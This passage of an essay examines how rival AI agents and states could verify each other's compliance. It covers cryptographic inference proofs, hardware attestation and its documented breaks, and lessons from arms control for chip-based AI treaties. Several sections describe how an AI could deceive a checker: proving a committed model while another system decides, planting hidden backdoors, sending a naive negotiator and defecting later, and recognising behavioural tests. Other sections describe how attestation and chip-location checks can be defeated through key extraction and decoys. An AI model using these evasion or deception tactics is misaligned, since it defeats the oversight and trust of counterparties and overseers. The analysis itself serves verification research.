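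By default, FlashProve checks only a single token, while Sable checks the whole reply. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, as Solberg notes. Sable's proof is about a whole-number version of the model, which picks the same most likely token as the ordinary version at only 86.3% of positions. A therefore has to use the whole-number version to make its actual decision, or B's proof will be about a slightly different agent.

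Spot checks are much faster than full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with an older full proof that takes 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the new method, the prover commits to the computation in about 6 milliseconds and reveals only a sampled path through the network, which the other side checks in 12 milliseconds.

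*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses sampling, so that developers can keep serving their models in the usual arithmetic. With its default settings, a reply can pass even if almost half of the computation or the tokens break the rules. Song had in mind providers that quietly swap in a cheaper model, which corrupts nearly everything, but a betrayal may need only one altered token, such as "sell" instead of "hold". If B checks 100 of a reply's 1,000 tokens at random, it has a one-in-ten chance of finding a single altered token, well short of the one-half chance that deters cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.

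Even when every token is checked, Song's proofs show only that a provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which chip did what. A provider trying to save money can't exploit this, because producing a valid record afterwards costs at least as much as serving honestly. But a rival that wants to defect isn't trying to save money, so it can run the agreed model, prove every answer, and let another system make the real decisions.

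Nisan Stiennon raised this objection in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, a forum essay about how cryptography could help AI systems cooperate. Stiennon thought that combining protected hardware with audits of chip factories might address it.

B could also try to leave A no spare capacity for a second system. Suppose A has 100 units of computing power and the agreed program needs 60. B could require A to use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. But B has to know that the total is 100, and A may own hidden chips or pretend that its chips are slow. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) pairs such proofs that capacity is in use with measures to find undeclared computation, which means keeping track of chips.

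### Trusting the device and trusting its surroundings

Attestation gives B evidence of what software a machine is running. A protected chip in the machine computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. B checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. The model runs in its ordinary form, without the extra computation needed to produce a proof, but B has to trust the chipmaker's keys and firmware.

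B also has to trust whatever surrounds the chip. Attestation has recently failed both because the mechanism itself was faulty and because someone bypassed a mechanism that was working correctly.

The WireTap attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2025, broke the device itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers extracted an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, which let them forge attestations. A month later, a similar attack called TEE.fail broke newer Intel and AMD chips. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads without protection while making them appear to run in Nvidia's protected mode.

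TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. A has that access because it owns the data centre, so the requirement doesn't protect B the way it may protect a cloud customer from outsiders. The equipment costs about $1,000, so any defection that gains A more than that would pay for it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need physical access. It uses software alone to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD server chips. With that secret, an attacker can make a compromised machine pass as a fully updated one.

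Attackers breached a server at Phala, a company that sells access to AI models on protected machines, even though the server's chip had not failed. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that they got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected hardware, and that the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

At another provider, NEAR AI, the hardware correctly reported which software was running, but that software had a flaw. One route for updating a model's weights could also run code. The route had no password, and a bug in NEAR AI's proxy let outsiders reach it. Volunteers had flagged the missing password in August 2026 but missed the two steps that the attacker used in November. So B can have an accurate report of which software A is running and still be wrong about what that software allows.

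### Reading a network and reading a program

FairBot's whole policy fits in a few lines of source code. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "keep your promises". Any tendency the model has to honour deals comes from many weights acting together and may change with the prompt, so B would need A's instructions as well as its weights.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification on every possible input. Engineers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system that runs on unmanned helicopters. They could do so because they could specify exactly what the program should do, and because its code has a structure that a proof can follow. A large neural network lacks both. B can't test every input either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5000</sup> different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A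 zero-knowledge proof covers only one of those prompts.

Even for small programs, verification depends on the proof checker and the specification. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof checkers for bugs, and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement. FlashProve has a related weakness because, as Pogorelec reports, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match. A specification can also fail even when the code follows it. The cryptocurrency Terra had no bug in its code, but it lost $45 billion of value in under a week in 2022 when buyers stopped believing in the scheme.

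With the payoffs used here, an interpretability tool would be good enough for B if it caught half of all disguised defectors and never flagged an honest agent. But B would have difficulty measuring how many the tool catches, because it can only test the tool on disguises it already knows. *Proof of Collusion* raises the possibility that an AI could rewrite itself to include a backdoor that activates only under rare conditions and is too hard for anyone to find. As a speculative remedy, it suggests letting the other AI retrain the suspect under encryption, which might remove a backdoor without exposing the suspect's design.

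As described earlier, a strategic system may recognize behavioural tests, but the tests are more useful when combined with the cryptography. If B tests a model and A then proves that its answers come from the same committed weights, A can't pass the tests with one model and negotiate with another. Constantin mentions that independent evaluators could also use this, since they currently can't tell whether the model they tested is the one the public gets.

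### Sending a small program instead

An AI could avoid the problem of reading networks by sending a short program to negotiate for it in a sealed arena, as people on the forum suggested in response to Hotz's worry about secrecy. Formal verification can handle short programs, and the systems that wrote them can stay private and unreadable. People could also negotiate this way.

Both sides still have to trust the arena's host. A dishonest host could misreport the verdict, much as the host convicted innocent agents in the town that Hyland-Wood and his colleagues simulated. A proof of computation would solve this problem by showing that the submitted programs produced the verdict, and it would take little computing power because the programs are small. The host might still leak the programs.

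It is harder to ensure that an AI will keep the agreements its negotiator makes. One critic in the forum discussion expected a superintelligence to send a negotiator that doesn't know its real aims, get the largest concessions it can, and defect later. B could verify every line of the negotiator's code without learning anything about the system that will act.

The arena can remove the need for obedience by carrying out the deal itself, for example by releasing two payments at once. Otherwise, each side could leave a deposit that it loses if it breaks the deal. B then has to watch what A does rather than understand how A thinks. It is easy to check whether A has delivered a file as promised, but hard to check whether it has kept a promise not to train a model in secret.

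### Building a successor together

Dai's proposal goes further by having the two systems jointly build a successor. They can choose a design that both understand, and once they have handed over their resources to it and shut down, neither has the means to break the deal.

A sceptic on LessWrong objected that the idea only moves the problem, because B now has to doubt A's promise to hand everything over instead of A's promise to cooperate. A defender replied that two parties can observe a neutral building site much more closely than they can observe each other, and that states already set up joint bodies such as the United Nations. The defender's case is stronger on construction, but it doesn't overcome the sceptic's doubt about the handover.

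To check construction, B can borrow a method from cryptography called cut and choose. A builds several supposedly identical machines, B picks some at random to take apart, and they use one of the rest. If A builds ten machines and rigs one, and B opens nine, B finds the rigged one nine times in ten. If A builds only two and B opens one, B still catches A half the time, which is just enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. The method works only if B can recognize a rigged machine after opening it.

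A timing test could help B confirm that A's distant machine uses the agreed chip. Suppose B writes a program that takes 10 seconds on that chip and 20 seconds on the fastest known simulation of it. If the correct answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, A probably ran the program on the real chip, unless A has altered chips or a faster simulation that B doesn't know about.

If the successor is a neural network, both sides have to watch its training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports on proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the operations that the method covers took about 131 seconds per 512 tokens. At that rate, one prover would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so the parties could only check samples. Even with a perfect record of the training, they would not know what goals the network had learned.

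The handover requires B to know what A owned. B can miss some chips, as long as it knows that whatever A kept back is too small to defeat the successor. That may be realistic when strength depends mostly on the amount of hardware, but not if a single hidden copy of A could steal the successor's weights or seize its machines. If the parties are so far apart that each needs its own successor, they also have to keep checking that the two copies stay the same.

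### Deals between people and AI systems

The same questions come up when one party is human. An AI whose goals differ from its developer's might admit this, or work honestly on safety research, in return for resources or fewer restrictions later. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny and colleagues call credible commitments by people a "fundamental bottleneck" for such deals. The staff who make a promise may leave, and their successors may feel no duty to keep it. The paper mostly suggests changing norms, for example by setting basic legal precedents and discouraging people from lying to AI systems.

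One reply is that people already solve this problem with institutions. Courts and central banks are more dependable than any individual who works in them, and several heads of state are less likely to cancel an agreement than a single employee. Cleo Nardo has proposed that an AI name people it trusts to keep a promise no court would enforce. The parties could also write part of a promise as code, such as a program that lists the conditions for lifting each restriction on the AI and alerts the public if a restriction stays in place after its conditions are met.

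Institutions can supply commitment and enforcement, but the AI also needs evidence that they exist and will act. A human creditor can look up the court and hire a lawyer, but an AI may know about its contract only from a prompt written by the party making the promise. The contract may not even be real, since developers also write prompts about invented situations to test their models. Signed records of where each piece of information came from would help, if the AI can check the signatures without relying on the developer.

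The AI will know some things from its training data, including how its developer treated earlier models. Developers who keep their promises in public could build a reputation this way. But they also choose the training data, and Anthropic has published research on giving models false beliefs by training them on made-up documents. Meanwhile, people can copy the AI, read its weights and run it as often as they like. Better decision theory won't make up for this disadvantage, because a company's board and its model have little reason to think they decide alike.

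### Does better AI help the checker or the deceiver?

More capable AI favours the checker when the parties can state a claim mathematically. A prover may be far more intelligent than its checker and still be unable to get a false statement accepted, as long as the cryptography holds and the software has no bugs. For Sable, Solberg calculates an error bound of 2<sup>−103</sup> per round of the proof. AI is also making these tools cheaper to build. According to Constantin, Claude helped write FlashProve, and the team checked the key guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard for people to audit.

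The same skills are also useful for breaking things, and Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks on companies that run models for others. A deceiver needs only one gap, so the checker has to close them all. But the checker can search for gaps before anything is at stake, and its repairs last. The developers of Rocq, for example, fixed the bugs that Stérin found using Claude, which a deceiver would have kept secret.

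When the checker has to find something hidden in a network, relative ability matters more. A system much more capable than its examiner can hide its plans better and recognize more of the examiner's tests. People would have this disadvantage when examining a superintelligence, but another superintelligence of similar ability would not. Progress in AI could therefore make it easier for AI systems to check each other and harder for people to check them, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects in *AGI Ruin*.

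One commenter on *Proof of Collusion* expects formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard, but thinks that if anyone could do it at scale, it would also make AI safety much easier. Checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one, so people could use such proofs too, as long as they can state precisely what the network must never do.

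## What does arms control show about checking a rival?

States have no source code from which to prove how they will behave, so arms negotiators have had to check what a rival has and does by counting ships, photographing missile silos and sending inspectors. Their record spans two centuries and involves states with a great deal to lose, unlike the experiments in which AI models played for points.

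### Why rivals don't settle

Wars and arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing at the start to the division they expect to end up with. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

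Fearon found two good explanations for why rational states might fight. One is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the war plan to support those claims would have helped Russia counter it.

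The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides know all the facts but at least one will later have a reason to break the deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated play doesn't help them, because whoever is betrayed first dies and can't retaliate.

A shift in power can cause the same problem. Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 unit a year, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. B's probability of winning a war is 0.6 this year but only 0.3 from next year on. B would lose 2 units by fighting, whether or not it wins.

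- If B fights now, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4.
- If B waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so A can then leave B as little as 0.1 a year. Even if A gives B everything this year, B gets 1.9 in total.

A can promise to keep sharing after it grows stronger, but nothing forces A to honor that promise. So B attacks, although both sides agree about the odds and would have preferred a lasting split near the middle.

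Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne. He found this explanation less convincing because states can usually add side payments. Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really commitment problems too.

Inspectors might have settled the disagreement between Russia and Japan. They could do nothing for B in the second example, who already knows everything.

### A deal without inspections

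*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that the fear of secret cheating, often used to explain arms races, doesn't fully explain them, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect it. The paper uses a model to explain why states so seldom allow this.

In the model, B can try to arm in secret and A tries to find out. Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A gives B better terms in return. Suppose first that A relies on its own spies and satellites. A deal is possible only if

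*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | How much the next period counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| *λ* | The chance that one period of secret effort produces the new weapon | 0.1 |
| *τ* | The chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded | ? |
| *k* | What one period of effort costs B | 0.05 |
| *S* | What the two sides together save by having a deal, which is also the most A can offer B for complying | 1 |
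| *W* − *V* | How much better off B is once armed than after A catches and punishes it | 6 |

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. B loses *k* now and has a chance *λ* of gaining *W* − *V* in the next period, so the temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.49.

The left side is B's expected loss. B loses the reward *S* if its effort succeeds, because A can see the finished weapon, and also if the effort fails but A detects it. With these numbers, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*), or 0.09 + 0.81*τ*. This is at least 0.49 when *τ* is about 0.49 or more.

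A therefore has to catch roughly half of unfinished efforts in each period. The one-shot game had a similar threshold, but here a persistent cheat has to escape detection repeatedly. If B kept trying until it either succeeded or got caught, it would succeed about 18% of the time.

The required detection rate depends heavily on the weapon. If B's gain from arming falls from 6 to 4, the required rate is only 27%. If B's chance of success in each period rises from 10% to 15%, the required rate is 82%. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban. A few hidden weapons change the balance much more when the other side has none. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are quick to make and look like civilian software.

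### When inspectors learn too much

If A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can admit inspectors. Suppose the inspectors learn only whether B is arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of inspection then always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and that inspection never has to be perfect. (They assume that A can respond before B's effort gets far.)

Real inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to meet a second condition. What A could gain by exploiting its new knowledge, plus what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, must not exceed what peace is worth to the two of them together.

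Suppose, in the example above, peace is worth 10 in total, conflict is worth 7 to A and 2 to B, and B could get 8 once armed. We can use these values to compare two inspection schemes.

| | Limited inspections | Thorough inspections |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of catching an unfinished effort** | 60% | 90% |
| **Value of conflict to A, using what it learned** | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| **Value of conflict to B** | 1.8 | 1.4 |
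| **Is a deal possible?** | Yes | No |

The thorough scheme fails because it makes conflict too attractive to A. With these numbers, once A's value from conflict exceeds about 7.46, no division of the 10 units gives both A enough to refrain from conflict and B enough to keep allowing inspections.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, no inspection can both reassure A and be safe for B. In Fearon's terms, a commitment problem keeps the information private. B would show that it isn't arming if A could promise not to use whatever else it saw.

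### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence couldn't confirm the suspension from outside the country. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, and some of it was discovered only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

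Inspectors could have settled the matter, but the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. One Iraqi agency, the Special Security Office, both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so anyone investigating the concealment would also learn about his security. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved this agency or Saddam's palaces, and recordings of his meetings show officials worrying about this risk. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

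Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their evidence for Iraq's motive is strong. It is less certain that inspections would have prevented the war, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded even if inspectors had found no weapons.

Negotiations between the world wars allow a better comparison, since the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one soon. The limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them.

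The same powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Conscripts could become soldiers quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Intrusive inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown by supervising a defeated Germany. But Britain refused to accept them at home because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried about its friends as well as its enemies, since France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

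During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached a similar deal, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's fixed missile silos without inspections on the ground.

Satellites couldn't track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

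The INF case supports the model less clearly than SALT I does, because the new sensor wasn't the only thing that changed. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what inspections would reveal. They concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to expose but wouldn't affect the balance of power. So how severe the trade-off looked depended partly on who was judging it.

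Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

### Three inspections or seven

The main dispute in the talks on banning nuclear tests was over how many inspections to allow. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so the United States wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In August 1960, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States suggested 20. By February 1963, the American demand had fallen to seven, while the Soviet Union would consider two or three.

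*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Even President Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many visits they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three visits would amount to spying.

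A misunderstanding made things worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Soviet officials understood Dean to have offered two to four visits, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this kind of compromise when inspections are too revealing. The drawback was that the treaty still allowed underground tests, and within weeks the United States was preparing a series of larger ones.

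In an earlier episode, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium on all nuclear testing from 1958 without any agreed inspections. It lasted for nearly three years and across two American presidencies, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, but the moratorium ended when the Soviet government announced in a broadcast on 30 August 1961 that it was resuming tests. A Soviet delegate later said the reason was that the United States had been ahead. Better monitoring could have calmed the American suspicions, but it couldn't have stopped a government willing to break the moratorium openly.

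### Agreements that nobody checks

States often sign arms control agreements without verification, which suggests that verification is not always the bottleneck for cooperation. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can confirm what states report. At lower levels, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight at all.

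The count shows that states often sign agreements that have no verification, but signing may not change what they do. It also counts a ban on something nobody wanted to build the same as a treaty that removed thousands of warheads. And even when an agreement has no formal oversight, each side may watch the other by its own means, as navies did between the world wars.

Some agreements have restrained states without verification. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which don't require inspections. They also mention weapons, such as neutron bombs, that the superpowers held back from deploying even though no formal agreement banned them. They think states comply mainly because they fear that rivals will respond in kind, and they cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that one side's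 violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities, and Hitler held back for fear of retaliation. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and within weeks the restraint was over. Both sides could detect bombing without inspectors, but the restraint collapsed because neither could tell an accident from a deliberate attack. False alarms undermine cooperation between programs in much the same way.

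The landmine and cluster munition bans are weaker evidence than they look, because the states that most valued the weapons could stay out. Tefera and colleagues report that 111 states signed the convention on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have used such weapons since. Lamberth and Scharre themselves conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that aren't especially valuable.

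The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 completely bans biological weapons, which states can develop in secret, but it has no standing inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and went on to run a very large covert weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Several states then tried to add a verification protocol but failed in 2001.

Daley explains that biology is difficult to inspect because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. He adds that the protocol also failed for political reasons, including disputes over export controls and defensive research. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensively they check compliance. The convention scored about 19, while START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear missiles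 and bombers, scored about 59. They think politics explains the exceptional cases better than the danger of the weapon does, although the scores depend on weights they chose.

Where states have accepted thorough checking, it has worked well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for monitoring nuclear materials, missiles and tests. Weaker systems did fail. Inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities when they concentrated on the ones states had declared, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon before 1991 despite inspections. Undiscovered failures are missing from the record, so even the strong systems may be less reliable than they appear. Still, the record does not show that checking a determined rival is hopeless.

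### How much checking is enough?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher considers the argument about three inspections or seven typical. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) argues that judging whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem in its own right. Instruments can't detect everything, and they can't determine how much of the remaining risk a government should tolerate. Agreements succeed when the people with power over them want a deal and think that workable verification won't be too burdensome.

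On this account, verification talks failed because the superpowers designed their inspections as adversaries, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy. They also failed because people who didn't want any agreement used real technical difficulties to block one.

One such difficulty was that a state could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large enough cavity. The effect is real, but to use it secretly, a state would have needed suitable rock, a great deal of digging, and a way to hide every other trace. As Daley describes, opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheating state would manage all of this and supporters assumed that it wouldn't, but neither assumption followed from the physics.

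The strongest evidence for Gallagher's view comes from a case where verification stopped being the stated obstacle. The Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not an American priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily. The two superpowers had observed two treaties limiting the size of nuclear explosions since 1977, although neither had been ratified, and they spent 1982 to 1990 renegotiating the checks on them (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993). *The politics of verification* argues that these talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda.

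Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is severe. Hawks on each side demand more access than the other side can safely give, so safer inspections would remove their objection. This argument applies to politicians who sincerely want assurance, but others would oppose the agreement anyway and will demand more whenever engineers meet their earlier demands. A negotiator may not be able to tell the two groups apart until inspections are good enough to satisfy the sincere one.

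In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) wrote that treating arms control as mainly a technical way to stabilize deterrence hinders more than it helps. She proposed that rivals make more of the decisions about verification together, so that verification reassures them as well as catching cheats.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley combines the trade-off with Gallagher's politics to argue that the two problems feed each other.

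1. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors can see.
2. Limited access leaves the other side in doubt.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying.

Improvements in AI could speed up this cycle. A better system for analysing inspection data detects more violations, but it also infers more secrets from data that looked harmless. Daley worries that under an agreement to monitor the computing power used to train AI, even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems will infer from records its rival has stored.

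The two inspection schemes in the table above show how this could happen. Suppose B has accepted the limited scheme, and A then gets a better system for analysing the same visits. If A's detection rate rises from 60% to 90%, but its value from conflict also rises from 7.2 to 7.6, the improvement ends a deal that was working.

However, B could respond by allowing fewer visits. If better analysis lets A reach a 60% detection rate from less data, the deal may become safer. The outcome depends on whether the new tools improve detection more than they improve spying, and on whether the parties can adjust access afterwards. Past improvements mostly helped. Satellites made SALT I possible, and the INF sensor let inspectors check one narrow question while hiding the rest. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* describes how experience with on-site inspections also made the United States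 and Russia willing to accept more intrusive checks under the New START treaty of 2010.

Daley gives no historical case of better monitoring ending an agreement, so the argument is best taken as a warning about design. He mainly recommends "filterability", which means building the monitoring system so that the inspected side can check for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on. He thinks no one has yet proven that this can be done against a hostile state.

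### From states to programs

The history of arms control supports a modified version of the view that verification is the bottleneck. Between 1964 and 1972, better satellites helped turn a failed negotiation into a successful one, without either superpower adopting a new theory of rational choice. But states often refused necessary checks that they could have built, because the checks were dangerous to them. Parties in this position need safe verification, and a promise not to exploit what inspectors see would be as useful to them as a better sensor.

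Enforcement matters as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that even perfect verification would not solve the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break a ban. The end of the test moratorium is an example, since everyone knew about the breach but nobody could reverse it.

Arms control can't test the decision-theory view directly, because no government has ever switched from causal to functional reasoning. In the models of Fearon and of Coe and Vaynman, ordinary self-interested players end up in conflict without making any mistake. A defender of the view could reply that ordinary self-interest is the problem. An updateless state would see that it gains from being the kind of state that never exploits inspections, and would keep to that policy after its inspectors came home. But its rival would need evidence that the state reasons this way before admitting the inspectors.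 States would struggle to provide that evidence, because an election or a coup can replace whoever made the promise.

AI agents might handle this trade-off better. An agent could bind itself to a rule about how it uses what it learns, and its counterpart could examine the rule. The two sides could also send a program as the inspector, have it report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then delete it, whereas human inspectors would remember details such as the layout of a palace. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could avoid the trade-off in the same way, but they warn that a rival may infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. An inspecting program would similarly need protection from whoever runs the machine.

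In other respects AI agents are harder to check than states. A battleship took years to build, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could update a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors leave. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, cheating that works this quickly has a high *λ*, so A needs a higher detection rate. An AI agent also risks more by letting a rival inspect it. Inspectors who see a missile factory learn some of its weaknesses, while a rival that obtains an agent's weights can copy the agent and practice attacks on the copy. Hotz's refusal to hand over source code is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off.

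States also expect to deal with each other for decades, and *S*, the reward that keeps B honest, consists of future benefits. Two agents that meet only once have no such benefits to lose, so they would need to settle everything in a single exchange or post deposits in advance.

Gallagher's argument applies more to the companies or governments that deploy AI agents than to the agents themselves. Two agents can follow a fixed rule, such as cooperating whenever the estimated chance of cheating is below 5%. But their deployers have to choose that threshold, and anyone who opposes the deal can argue for a stricter one, such as 1%.

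## Can AI agreements between states be checked through chips and data centres?

Most proposals for checking AI agreements concentrate on chips, because data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone can copy and hide. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and using them in large numbers takes big buildings and a lot of electricity. The battleships limited by interwar naval treaties were similarly hard to build and hide.

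Suppose two states agree not to carry out undeclared training runs of more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the figure the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators rely on developers to report such totals and have no independent technical way to check them. A state that doesn't trust its rival's reports has to count the rival's chips, locate them, find out what they computed, and search for any hidden ones.

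### How many chips does a violation need?

During training, an Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), treaty proposals set strict limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table shows how long a state would need to reach each limit if its chips lost no time coordinating.

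| Limit on operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Inspectors can ignore a lone site with 1,000 chips if the limit is 10<sup>27</sup>, but the same site could break the agreement within a year if the limit is 10<sup>25</sup>. At that lower limit, a site with 10,000 chips could do so between two quarterly inspections.

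### Counting chips and keeping track of them

New chips are fairly easy to count. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, one company makes the lithography machines they require, and three make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at these plants could enter every new chip in a registry and track it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments could halt production if that failed.

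Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Someone who gathered 1% of that million could finish a forbidden training run in a month, if the chips were as fast as H100s.

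A registry records where a chip went, but not whether it is still there. Inspectors can count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave, which requires no new technology (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Alternatively, chips could report their own location.

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
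2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip at most 600 km away.

The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. The weak point is that anyone who extracts the chip's key can give it to a decoy near the server and move the real chip anywhere. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The network would reveal little beyond each chip's rough location.

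American lawmakers want such checks to stop smuggling, not to support a treaty. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to a summary of an NBC story by the Russian state agency Sputnik (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, which could be location signals, inspections or statements from companies.

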